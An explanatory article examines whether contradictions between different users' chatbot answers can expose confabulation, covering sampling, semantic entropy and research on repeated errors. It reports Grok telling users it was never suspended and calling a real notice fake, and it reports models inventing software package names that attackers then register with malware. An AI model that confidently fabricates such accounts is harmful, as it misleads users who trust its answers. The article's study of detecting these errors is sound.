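# Disagreement between users' chatbot conversations as a sign of confabulation

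## How one chatbot gives its users different answers

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Grok answers each user in a separate conversation, and two users who ask the same question sometimes get answers that cannot both be true. A well-documented case involves Grok, which Elon Musk's company xAI makes and runs on the social network X. Users there ask it questions in public posts, and anyone can read its replies. On 11 August 2025, X suspended Grok's account, for less than thirty minutes according to users cited by Gizmodo (2025). When the account came back, people asked Grok what had happened.

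Grok gave users conflicting accounts of its suspension. In one reply that NDTV (2025) reproduced, it said "I'm back and was never suspended" and called a screenshot of the suspension notice fake. A second reply blamed answers that people had found antisemitic, and a third blamed posts citing the International Court of Justice and UN reports on genocide in Gaza. Rizwan (2025), in *Grok Pulled Offline, Then Reappears. Did Israel-Gaza Comments Spark It?*, reports a French reply that blamed statistics on American homicide rates by race, which had drawn mass reports, and a Portuguese one that suggested "bugs or mass reports". X gave no official explanation, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims*. The same day, in a post quoted by The Hill, Musk called the suspension "a dumb error" and said Grok did not know the reason for it.

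Even without Musk's post or any idea of the true reason, readers could tell that at least one reply was false, because either X had suspended the account or it had not. The stated reasons conflict less clearly, since a suspension can have several causes. Still, anyone who read four or five of them side by side would have doubted that Grok had access to the real one. If Musk was right, they were all guesses, though one may have been correct by luck.

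A *confabulation* is a false answer that a model gives confidently and without basis in what it learned in training or was given. Researchers also use rival definitions, which the next section compares. Readers noticed the confabulation on X because Grok's replies were public. Most chatbot conversations are private, so a user who gets a made-up answer sees only that answer, which usually looks fine. The question is whether users or the company could deliberately compare answers across millions of private conversations, as Grok's readers did by accident.

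### One model, many conversations

The model behind a chatbot is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, points out that the weights stay frozen while people use the model, so it does not keep learning, and that what changes from one conversation to the next is the input text. An *instance* is one running conversation with a chatbot. Many instances can run on the same weights at once, and an instance normally has no access to other users' conversations. So if one user gets 1951 as the date of a treaty and another gets 1953, the product does not ordinarily compare the two answers.

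Users often picture a single assistant that remembers them. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes people who opened a new conversation with lines such as "i have code that you and i were working on earlier". Some products do now carry notes about a user from one conversation to another, but these notes are separate for each user and don't connect one user's answers with another's.

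### How the model picks a word

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, go through the steps. The model takes in all the text so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a score. A formula then turns the scores into probabilities. If token *i* has score $z_i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

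where $T$ is the *temperature*, a setting that the operator chooses. A low temperature piles the probability onto the top-scoring token, and a high one spreads it out. The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and starts again with the longer text.

In Hydari and Iqbal's example, a customer-service assistant has four possible next steps, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The last column below gives the chance that two users, each with an independent draw, get different steps. It is not in their tutorial but can be calculated from their figures as one minus the sum of the squared probabilities.

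| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate case | Ask for details | Deny request | Two users differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 | 24% |
| 1.0 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 | 53% |
| 2.0 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 | 68% |

The scores are the same in every row. At temperature 1, one step is clearly the most likely, but two users would get different steps here slightly more than half the time.

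A small difference can also grow, because each chosen token becomes part of the text that the model continues. Suppose a model has no reliable record of when a minor politician was born and happens to generate 1951. The age it gives for her at her first election will then tend to fit that date, and the paragraph will read as coherent, but another user may get an equally coherent paragraph based on 1948.

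The random draws come from an algorithm that turns a starting number, the *seed*, into a seemingly random sequence. With the same seed, weights, input and numerical conditions, the model produces the same text again. Ordinary users cannot hold all of these fixed. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that OpenAI has offered developers a seed setting but warned that identical requests may still produce slightly different outputs. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports that users cannot choose the temperature for GPT-5.

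### Why identical prompts still differ at temperature zero

A chatbot's answers can vary even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the top-scoring token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this variation to rounding and changes in server load. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add numbers. A user's scores can therefore shift in their last digits depending on how busy the service is. This usually has no effect, but it can change which token scores highest when two are nearly tied.

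Thinking Machines Lab gave an open model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 texts gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Both are correct because Queens is part of New York City, so a program that looked only for differences in wording would have raised a false alarm. After the company rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the output, all 1,000 texts were identical, but the model ran somewhat more slowly. The effect persists elsewhere, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (November 2026) still treats it as a problem for anyone who assumes that temperature zero gives reproducible output.

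In a public chatbot, the variation that remains at temperature zero is probably minor compared with the variation from ordinary sampling. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) repeated identical prompts at temperature zero and found distinct outputs in about 24% of runs for GPT-4o mini and about 9% for a small Llama model. At a temperature of 0.7, almost every run produced a new text. Both models are small and now old, and the figures count differences in wording, not meaning.

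### What the model receives besides the question

Two users who type the same words rarely send the model the same input. According to Lin, a deployed model also receives instructions from the company, the conversation so far, and any material that the product retrieves, such as search results. Products with memory add stored information about the user. *PersistBench* (2026) describes the simplest arrangement, in which the product puts all of this stored information into the prompt alongside the new question. If a nurse and a tax lawyer both ask about a drug's side effects, the model may therefore receive two rather different prompts.

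A chatbot can give two users different answers without confabulating, because it may retrieve different material for each. *The Cross-User Consistency Problem* (2026), an engineering blog post from tianpan.co, gives the example of two analysts at one company who ask its assistant for the third quarter's churn rate, the share of customers who left. One gets 4.2% and the other gets 4.8%. Neither figure is wrong. The analysts asked at different times, and the search step ranked slightly different passages for each.

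Lin also distinguishes the distribution of possible answers a model has learned from the single sample a user sees. Comparing users' conversations relies on this distinction. A user who sees one sample can't tell whether the model would have given the same answer 99 times in 100 or only 30. A thousand users who asked the same question have a thousand samples, and the company may already have all of them in its records. The samples are messy, though, because each came from a different context.

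### The argument in six premises

When incompatible answers go to different users who asked the same thing, that is *cross-user disagreement*. The proposal is to pool the answers and use the disagreement as a sign of confabulation. Part of its appeal lies in what it doesn't need. Overseers (the company's own staff, a regulator, outside researchers) cannot check millions of answers against the facts, and for many questions they have no reference answer to check against. A contradiction is visible without one. As an argument, the proposal runs as follows:

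1. **Confabulated answers vary between conversations.** A model that invents the same thing every time gives comparison nothing to find. "False answers that vary and false answers that repeat" tests this premise.
2. **Overseers can measure the variation.** They need to tell "Queens" against "New York City" from 1951 against 1948, and to do so by machine. See "Measuring disagreement in meaning".
3. **Confabulation is the main cause of the variation.** The two churn rates had another cause, and "Causes of disagreement other than confabulation" asks how common such cases are.
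4. **Someone can collect the contradictions.** Users might do it themselves, which is the subject of "User audits and the public record of Grok's replies". The company might do it from its records, but then it could also just put the question to the model again many times, and "What company logs add to rerunning a question" weighs the two against each other.
5. **Collecting them need not expose users.** People tell chatbots about their health, their marriages and their employers. "Privacy limits on pooling transcripts" takes this up.
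6. **A contradiction can lead to a correction.** It reveals that some answer is false but not which one, and "From a contradiction to a correction" follows what has to happen next.

If all six hold, overseers can find where a model is confabulating by pooling the contradictions between its users' conversations, and can have the false answers corrected. "What the evidence supports" evaluates the argument as a whole.

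Most of these premises can be partly true, with different consequences for the method. If only half of all confabulations vary between conversations, the method is still useful for that half but misses the other. If confabulation causes only a tenth of the disagreement, overseers have to sort through nine false alarms for every confabulation they find.

### What exists already

Nobody appears to have built the whole system or described it in a single published proposal, but researchers have studied its parts separately.

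The most studied method is *resampling*, which means putting one question to a model several times in fresh conversations and comparing the answers. Jannik Kossen of Oxford, who worked on a 2024 version of the method, compared it for Scientific American to noticing that a certain person is prone to "inconsistent stories". The researcher asks all the questions, and users' conversations are not used. *A statistical measure of trust in generative AI* (2026) reviews this family of methods and cautions that some of them look for contradictions within a model's own output, which many false statements don't produce.

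The largest public collection of real chatbot conversations, WildChat, contains 1,039,785 transcripts of people talking to ChatGPT between April 2023 and May 2024. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) drew 100,000 English-language conversations from it to study how such exchanges go wrong. Grok's public replies are another large source, and *Fact-check?* (2026) compared them with the notes that X's users write to correct posts.

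The nearest thing to a test of cross-user disagreement is the benchmark *ConsistencyAI* (2025), for which Banyas, Sharma and colleagues asked 25 models for five facts on each of 15 topics. They repeated each request 100 times, each time describing a different fictional American as the person asking, and measured how similar the answers were in meaning. As a control, they also ran each request 100 times with the same fictional person, to separate the effect of who is asking from chance. Average similarity ranged from 0.67 for the least consistent model to 0.91 for the most consistent, where 1 means identical in meaning. The most consistent was Grok-4, three months after the suspension. This is less surprising given that the benchmark covers open-ended political topics, not something that happened to the chatbot the same day.

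*ConsistencyAI* uses no real conversations, and Banyas and colleagues say they do not check whether the facts are true. So a model would lose points for giving two people different but accurate facts about immigration, and would score very well if it told everybody the same falsehood.

The remedies that tianpan.co recommends can also make answers consistent without making them true. The post observes that inconsistency stays invisible "until two users compare notes", and proposes removing it, for instance by storing the answer to a common question and giving it to everyone who asks something similar. The two analysts would then have received the same answer. But if the stored answer were a confabulation, every user would get it, and comparing notes would not reveal the error.

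## False answers that vary and false answers that repeat

The same falsehood can reach every user through a stored answer, or because a model produces it afresh in every conversation. A false answer is a *varying error* if its content changes from one conversation to another, and a *repeated error* if it is the same in most or all of them. The first premise of the argument is that confabulations are varying errors. Whether that is true depends partly on what "confabulation" means, and researchers use the word in at least three ways.

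### Three meanings of "confabulation"

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use "confabulation" for claims that are "both wrong and arbitrary". An answer is arbitrary if it depends on details that should make no difference, such as the random seed. For example, when asked "What is the target of Sotorasib?", a cancer drug, a model given identical instructions sometimes correctly names the protein variant KRAS G12C and sometimes wrongly names KRAS G12D. They exclude systematic failures of reasoning and errors that a model makes consistently because its training data contained a common misconception.

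This definition makes the first premise true automatically, because an error that never varied would not count as a confabulation. Sebastian Farquhar acknowledged this limit when the University of Oxford (2024) announced the work: "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, define confabulation differently. They call a confident false answer a confabulation if no rewording of the question, change of instruction or change of sampling settings brings out the correct answer. If any of these does, they call the error a *semantic illusion*. The term comes from psychology. People asked "how many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" tend to answer "two", even though they know that it was Noah. The idea is that the model has the right information but a particular wording failed to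 elicit it. By this test, the Sotorasib error is a semantic illusion, not a confabulation. Yarin Gal of Oxford co-wrote both papers.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses "confabulation" most broadly. The generative AI profile of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), which is voluntary guidance for organisations, applies the term to any "confidently stated but erroneous or false content" that may mislead users. It also includes output that departs from the prompt or contradicts something the system generated earlier in the same context. Under this definition, confabulations do not always vary between conversations, because many confident errors are the same every time.

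The meanings of these terms are still not settled. Kim and colleagues reviewed 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% define it as confident error. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, another 2026 paper, still uses "confabulation" for answers that are arbitrary or inconsistent across repeats.

### Where familiar errors fall

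The definitions combine two questions that are useful to separate: whether the answers vary across conversations and whether any of them is correct.

| | Some conversations get the correct answer | No conversation gets the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Answers vary** | Whether X had suspended Grok | Why X had suspended Grok; a typical invented citation |
| **Answers stay the same** | Every answer is correct, so there is no error | A popular misconception; an outdated fact. **Disagreement is silent here** |

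Farquhar and colleagues count the errors in the top row as confabulations, whereas Kim and colleagues count those in the right-hand column. Only the errors in the top right cell meet both definitions. NIST's definition covers all three cells that contain errors.

Grok appears twice because its users were asking both whether X had suspended the account and why. Its replies disagreed on the first question, so some of them were correct on that point. Its explanations belong on the right if all of them were wrong, which is likely but not certain.

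An invented citation usually falls in the top right cell, because many combinations of author, title and year are plausible. An outdated fact falls in the bottom right. For example, a model whose training ended before an election will give every user the name of the previous office-holder until the product looks up the news. A popular misconception also falls in the bottom right if the training data repeat it often enough.

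If a confabulation must have no basis in what the model learned, then misconceptions and outdated facts are not confabulations, since the model did learn them. This definition removes the most obvious counterexamples to the premise, but it does so by relabelling errors that overseers would still want to find. It also doesn't settle whether baseless answers always vary. The evidence on invented software packages below makes it fairly clear that some don't.

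In the table, "vary" means vary across all the ways users phrase the question. An error can recur each time someone reruns one wording but disappear under another. Because users phrase the question differently, pooling their answers could expose such an error where rerunning a single prompt would miss it.

### How often the correct answer turns up

Kim and colleagues provide the best available numbers on this table's columns. They tested two small open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 3 12B, on short-answer factual questions from two public collections, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. The models had to answer from memory, without a search tool.

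The procedure, which they call a re-elicitation test, goes as follows. For each question they prepared 30 paraphrases that kept the meaning and added no hints. They combined these with three instructions that asked only for an answer, and with five sampling settings. When a model got the original question wrong, they looked at what it answered under all the other conditions:

- If at least one answer was correct, the error was a semantic illusion.
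- If no answer was correct but the model expressed uncertainty at least once, they labelled the question "expressed uncertainty", which they do not regard as hallucination.
- If every answer was wrong and confident, the error was a confabulation.

They then repeated the labelling with a fourth instruction, which was to say "I don't know" if uncertain. The labels stabilised after about ten paraphrases, and the shares below are for ten. The miss rates are averages over seven published detection methods that rely on signs of uncertainty. None of these methods had access to the paraphrases or the labels.

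| | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of wrongly answered questions, no permission to say "I don't know" | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.02 |
| Share with permission | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Missed by detectors, no permission | 34.2% | 35.6% | 22.9% |
| Missed by detectors, with permission | 50.4% | 35.9% | 30.8% |

The figure of 0.62 supports comparing conversations. In a semantic illusion, the model answers the original question wrongly but some rewording of it correctly, so its answers must vary. For these models and questions, comparison could therefore reveal at least 62% of errors in principle. The true share is probably higher, because the confabulations may vary too. The labels record only whether each answer was correct, not whether two wrong answers matched, so the 0.36 includes both errors that comparison would reveal and errors that it would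 miss.

Comparing conversations can fail to expose a false answer, because the correct answer can be quite rare. For the median semantic illusion, it appeared for only 17% of the paraphrases with Gemma and 13% with Llama. If ten users' conversations were independent draws at those rates, at least one user would get the correct answer 84% of the time with Gemma and 75% of the time with Llama. With only two users, the chance that exactly one of them gets it is 28% with Gemma and 23% with Llama. A handful of conversations would therefore often reveal a disagreement, but two usually wouldn't unless the wrong answers also differed from each other.

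Allowing the models to say "I don't know" cut the confabulation share from 0.36 to 0.04, and nearly all of the difference went to expressed uncertainty. A question labeled as uncertain could still have produced a confident falsehood most of the time, because a single uncertain answer among the conditions was enough to change the label. That mixture would be useful evidence for an overseer who can look at many conversations. If one user gets a firm date and another gets "I don't know", the answers don't contradict each other, but they suggest that the date is a guess.

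Without such permission, the detectors missed confabulations and semantic illusions at about the same rate. With it, they missed 50.4% of the confabulations and about a third of the semantic illusions, probably because the remaining confabulations are those where the model never hedged, which leaves little uncertainty to detect. The 50.4% figure is uncertain, though, because it rests on the 4% of questions that kept the label, and miss rates varied widely between methods, with a standard deviation of 34 percentage points.

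The same pattern appeared when Kim and colleagues tried to fix the errors. Uncertainty-based methods corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they flagged but under 4% of the confabulations. Methods that supplied outside knowledge corrected roughly 20% of the confabulations. Among the uncertainty-based methods, detectors that read the model's internal activations were the best at finding confabulations, but users who compare their answers have no access to those activations.

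Kim and colleagues point out that the confabulation share is an upper bound, because testing more paraphrases might bring out a correct answer but could not undo one already given. Both models are also far smaller than those behind the main public chatbots in late 2026. It is unclear what the shares would be for a frontier model, which would know the answers to most of these trivia questions and fail on a different, harder set.

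### Why rare facts produce varying errors

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of lead author Adam Kalai, telling it to respond only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

Their explanation concerns *arbitrary facts*, which no pattern predicts. A birthday is an example, because a model can't work it out the way it can work out the plural of a word it has seldom seen. Their argument builds on Alan Turing's finding that the share of items that appear exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of how much the sample has missed. Suppose 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once. Then roughly 20% of the birthdays that people might ask about do not appear at all, and a model that answers anyway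 will get nearly all of these wrong.

Kalai and colleagues prove a version of this for base models, meaning models that have learned to predict text but have not yet had the further training that turns them into assistants. With probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here err is the model's error rate and sr is the *singleton rate*, the share of training examples whose fact appears only once. $|E|$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays), $N$ is the number of training examples, and $\delta$ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are, which is typically small for base models. For birthdays, with a billion training examples, the second and third terms are about half a percentage point each. So a singleton rate of 20% means an error rate of at least about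 19%, minus $\delta$.

The theorem is about the number of errors and does not imply that they vary. For facts like birthdays, it seems fairly safe to assume that they do, because nothing in the training data favours one wrong date over another. If a model spread its probability evenly over all 365 dates, two users would get different dates 99.7% of the time. Real models, however, give some dates more probability than others. With 60% of the probability on 1 January and the rest spread evenly, two users would get different dates 64% of the time, and with 95% on 1 January, only about 10% of the time. A model with a strong enough default can therefore give many users the same baseless answer.

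False answers also repeat more when there are fewer possible answers. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials. The correct answer is 1. They attribute the errors to the model being bad at the task rather than missing a fact, since a related model that reasons step by step counts letters reliably. Ten users comparing answers would have noticed a disagreement, but two users would often have received the same wrong number.

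Misconceptions have a different origin, which Kalai and colleagues call "garbage in, garbage out". If thousands of web pages contain the same false claim, the model learns it the same way it learns a true one, so there is no reason for its answers to vary. Later training removes some common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. It presumably works best on the famous ones, leaving obscure ones that comparing conversations would not reveal.

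Later training also affects whether a model answers "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten influential benchmarks give no credit for that answer. A wrong answer then scores no worse than an abstention, so a model tuned to score well on such tests will tend to give a specific date even when the most it could support is "sometime in the autumn". This is bad for a single user but useful to anyone comparing answers, because specific guesses contradict each other more visibly than vague ones.

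This account explains invented citations less well than wrong birthdays, if an earlier paper by Kalai and Santosh Vempala is right. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) finds no statistical reason for this first stage of training to cause errors about facts that tend to appear more than once, such as references to books and articles. Invented citations must then have another cause, perhaps the limits of particular models or users who ask for a source that does not exist.

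Models fabricate most about rare subjects, a finding that *PhantomBench* (2026) describes as well established. The fewest users will have asked the same question about these subjects, so a pool of conversations offers the least to compare for the errors most likely to vary. A widespread misconception, however, may come up in thousands of conversations that all contain the same false answer.

### Errors that survive resampling

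The clearest evidence that many errors repeat comes from Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*. For each question that a model got wrong, they sampled 15 more answers at a temperature of 0.5. They called the error *self-consistent* if all 15 meant the same as the original wrong answer, and *inconsistent* otherwise. They counted both kinds in nine open models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters.

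As the models got larger, inconsistent errors became much less frequent, while self-consistent errors stayed about level or even rose slightly. If this trend continues, comparing answers will catch a smaller share of a model's mistakes as models improve. That is far from certain, since the largest of these models is small by the standards of late 2026 and the tests covered only trivia and school science. Still, the direction makes sense given the account above. A larger model retains more rare facts, so it makes fewer inconsistent errors, but size alone does not remove falsehoods from the training data.

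Tan and colleagues also tested how well existing detectors find each kind of error. One was semantic entropy, Farquhar and colleagues' method, which measures how widely sampled answers vary in meaning. Each detector's result is the probability that it gives a random wrong answer a higher error score than a random correct one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Semantic entropy achieved between 0.82 and 0.92 on inconsistent errors and between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent ones.

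That collapse was nearly guaranteed, because Tan and colleagues selected errors on which 15 samples agreed and then applied a method that relies on disagreement. Less predictably, detectors trained on the model's internal activations also did worse on self-consistent errors, though they stayed well above chance. So at least part of the difficulty seems to come from the errors themselves, which look more like correct answers even in the model's activations.

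The definition counts an error as inconsistent if even one of the 15 answers deviated, so most users would see the same false answer for some of the "inconsistent" errors. But all 15 samples used the same wording and a fairly low temperature. Real users vary in their wording and context, so they would probably get different answers for some errors that this test counts as consistent. Kim and colleagues' semantic illusions are a reason to expect this.

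### Invented software packages

Code written by chatbots provides an unusually clean test of whether baseless answers repeat. When a chatbot writes code, it often tells the user to install a package, a bundle of ready-made code from a public registry. Sometimes no package of that name exists, which researchers can confirm by checking the registry, without comparing any answers.

Joseph Spracklen and colleagues generated 576,000 pieces of code with 16 models from 2023 and 2024 and found over 205,000 distinct invented package names. In a follow-up experiment, described by the security company Socket, they reran 500 prompts that had already led to an invented name, ten times each. In 43% of cases, the invented name came back every time.

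This is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the first premise. The names have no basis in the sense that no such packages exist, yet over two fifths of them are as stable as a learned fact. The other 57% failed to reappear at least once, so the result does not refute the premise. The experiment also started from prompts that had already produced an invented name, which favours names the model produces often.

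Attackers can exploit false answers that repeat. If models keep recommending a software package that doesn't exist, someone can register the name, upload malware under it and wait for users to install it. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) found that people had registered about 1% of the invented names in the study within six months, at least one of them with malware.

Answers about packages can also vary without contradicting each other. Suppose one user's code imports an invented package and another's imports a real one for the same task. Neither answer rules out the other, because many packages can serve the same purpose. A search for contradictions would miss the invented package, whereas a registry lookup would show from the first answer alone that it doesn't exist.

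### Errors that different companies' models share

If one model keeps giving the same answer, an overseer might ask another company's model and see whether it disagrees. This helps less if the two models make the same mistakes.

Churilov gave the prompts from Spracklen's study to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, all released between October 2025 and March 2026. He collected 199,840 responses, one per prompt from each model, and checked the package names against the live registries. Depending on the model, between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages mentioned did not exist.

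Any two models shared between 17% and 34% of the invented package names that either had produced. All five had only 104 names in common, out of 2,282 distinct inventions (under 5%). But Churilov's counts imply that those 104 names made up 2,699 of the 6,363 mentions of invented packages, or 42%. A second model would therefore seem a much better check to an overseer who counts distinct errors than to one who counts how often users run into them.

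Churilov suggests two causes. The first is that providers train on similar public text, including tutorials that often refer to a package by an informal name. The second is that models apply naming conventions too broadly, so they are all prone to producing a name that follows the pattern of real packages. Just over half of the 104 names differed from a real package's name by a single character. Neither cause is specific to one company, so further training by one provider would not remove the error from other providers' models.

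Some evidence points the other way. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) examined code from five newer models, found 47 invented Python modules among 403, and concluded that newer models tend to make one-off mistakes rather than converge on a single invented name. Spracklen's team had likewise found that 81% of invented names were each produced by only one model. I think these findings conflict with Churilov's less than they seem to. When most names are one-offs and a few are very common, a sample of 47 inventions will contain mainly one-offs. Churilov's dataset is far larger and more recent, so it should carry more weight in estimating how often the common names occur.

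The evidence is also mixed for questions with factual answers. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error in every sample. They also built a detector that combines the internal activations of the model being tested with those of a second model, and it found these repeated errors better than a detector that used the first model alone. Some of the low overlap must be because the Llama model is five times as large and answers more questions correctly.

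*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) removes that effect by looking only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and measuring how often they picked the same wrong option. Across many models on multiple-choice tests, it finds substantial correlation, with more accurate models agreeing more in their errors. The multiple-choice format exaggerates this agreement somewhat, because two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time, and test writers often include one especially tempting wrong option. Open questions leave more room for answers to differ. When Kalai and colleagues asked three companies' chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, they got three different titles, all wrong.

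It is therefore worth asking a second model, particularly about obscure facts, but its agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two people who looked the matter up separately. The finding about accurate models suggests that this evidence may become even weaker.

### Why extra answers stop helping

Users of a single chatbot are in a worse position than someone who consults several, because all their answers come from the same weights. NIST uses the term "algorithmic monoculture" for the general problem that many people who rely on one model for their decisions become prone to failing together. Having many users doesn't make up for this, as a small calculation shows.

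Suppose users ask a chatbot yes-or-no questions, it is wrong 30% of the time, and an overseer takes the majority answer to each question. If errors are independent, each conversation has a 30% chance of producing the wrong answer to any question. Suppose instead that the chatbot gives the same wrong answer in every conversation to one question in five, and has a 12.5% chance of error on the rest, independently in each conversation. A single user would still see an error rate of 30%, since 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3.

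| Conversations compared | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, one question in five always wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 23.4% |
| 11 | 7.8% | 20.1% |
| 101 | under 0.01% | 20.0% |

When errors are independent, the majority answer from about a hundred conversations is almost always right. But if the chatbot repeats the same false answers on a fifth of the questions, the majority barely improves after the eleventh conversation, and even a million more would leave it wrong on that fifth. Users would never disagree on those questions, because they would all get the same false answer. On the other four fifths, eleven users would disagree about 77% of the time, which would alert the overseer to a problem.

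The example favors the majority answer by assuming that the chatbot is usually right wherever its answers vary. For the median semantic illusion in Kim and colleagues' experiment, the correct answer appeared for fewer than one in five paraphrases. Users would get conflicting answers to such a question, which is what an overseer hopes for. But unless the wrong answers varied so much that each was rarer than the correct one, the most common answer would be false, and an overseer who changed the minority answers to match it would replace the only correct ones.

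## Measuring disagreement in meaning

The eleven users in that calculation asked yes-or-no questions, so it was easy to tell whether the answers they got matched. Chatbots mostly answer in sentences, and answers with the same meaning are usually worded differently. Semantic entropy, the measure used by Farquhar and colleagues' detector, is designed to ignore these differences in wording.

### Semantic entropy step by step

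The method has three steps:

1. Resample the question. Farquhar and colleagues drew ten answers at temperature 1.
2. Sort the answers into groups with the same meaning. A second language model judges whether one answer *entails* another, which means that the second must be true if the first is. Two answers belong together only if each entails the other. The question counts as context, so "Paris" matches "The capital of France is Paris" if the question was about France's capital.
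3. Work out what share of the answers each group holds, and calculate the entropy of those shares.

If group $k$ holds a share $p_k$ of the answers, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

Suppose five of ten answers date a treaty to 1951, three to 1953 and two to 1948. The groups contribute 0.347, 0.361 and 0.322, so $H$ is about 1.03 nats, the unit for entropy with natural logarithms. For ten answers, $H$ ranges from 0 when all agree to 2.30 when all differ.

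This is the simpler, "discrete" version, which only counts answers. The full version weights each answer by the probability the model assigned to it. The two performed about equally well in Farquhar and colleagues' tests, which matters for comparing users' conversations because transcripts normally don't include those probabilities.

### From sampled answers to users

The same shares also give the chance that users will contradict each other. Assume that each user's answer is an independent draw from the same distribution, with probability $p_k$ of falling into group $k$, and that answers in different groups are incompatible. For two users, the chance of a conflict is one minus the sum of the squared shares, as it was for the customer-service assistant:

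$$1 - \sum_k p_k^2$$

All $n$ users land in group $k$ with probability $p_k^n$, so the chance of at least one conflict among them is

$$1 - \sum_k p_k^n$$

| How the model's answers split | Entropy (nats) | Two users conflict | At least one conflict among five | Among twenty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 1.03 | 0.62 | 0.97 | over 0.99 |
| 50%, 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.94 | over 0.99 |
| 80%, and ten rare answers at 2% each | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.99 |
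| 95%, 5% | 0.20 | 0.095 | 0.23 | 0.64 |

Entropy and the probability of conflict between two users don't always rank questions in the same order. One common answer with ten rare alternatives can have a higher entropy than an even split between two answers, even though two users are less likely to conflict over it. An overseer who cares about how likely two users are to conflict could use the quadratic Rényi entropy, $-\ln \sum_k p_k^2$, which always rises when that probability rises. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) uses this measure in place of the ordinary entropy.

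A large pool of conversations can reveal rare errors that a small sample misses. If a model gives one answer 95% of the time and a conflicting answer 5% of the time, ten samples will all agree 60% of the time, and the measured entropy will then be zero. Among a hundred users, at least one conflict will appear 99.4% of the time. This makes the mere presence of a conflict a poor warning sign in a large pool. If the 95% answer is correct, the model is fairly reliable on that question, but an overseer who flagged every conflict would treat it like a question on which the model guesses blindly. The overseer therefore needs to know what share of users got each answer.

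Real users only roughly fit the assumption of independent draws from one distribution, because their contexts differ and some products reuse stored answers.

### The original experiments

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six open models from 2023, with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. They used five sets of questions covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and arithmetic word problems. Some sets come with passages that contain the answers. The researchers withheld these passages because the models would otherwise have made too few errors to study. GPT-4 graded the models' answers.

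Their main score was the *AUROC*, which Tan and colleagues also used. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy scored 0.790. Entropy calculated from exact wording scored 0.691, so sorting answers by meaning made a substantial difference. A classifier trained on the model's internal state scored 0.687. Showing the model the sampled alternatives and then asking whether its own answer was true gave a score of 0.698.

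Farquhar and colleagues regard the scores as a lower bound on how well semantic entropy detects confabulations, as they define the term, because the wrong answers in this test included repeated errors.

### Checking one sentence at a time

An older method looks for disagreement within longer texts. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, had GPT-3 write 238 passages in the style of Wikipedia, mostly about people, and then write 20 further versions of each at temperature 1. They scored every sentence of the original passage against every new version. In one variant, an entailment model estimates the probability that version $S^n$ contradicts sentence $r_i$, and the score is the average over all $N$ versions:

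$$S(i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} P(\text{contradict} \mid r_i, S^n)$$

Another variant asks a chatbot whether each version supports the sentence, counting "yes" as 0 and "no" as 1.

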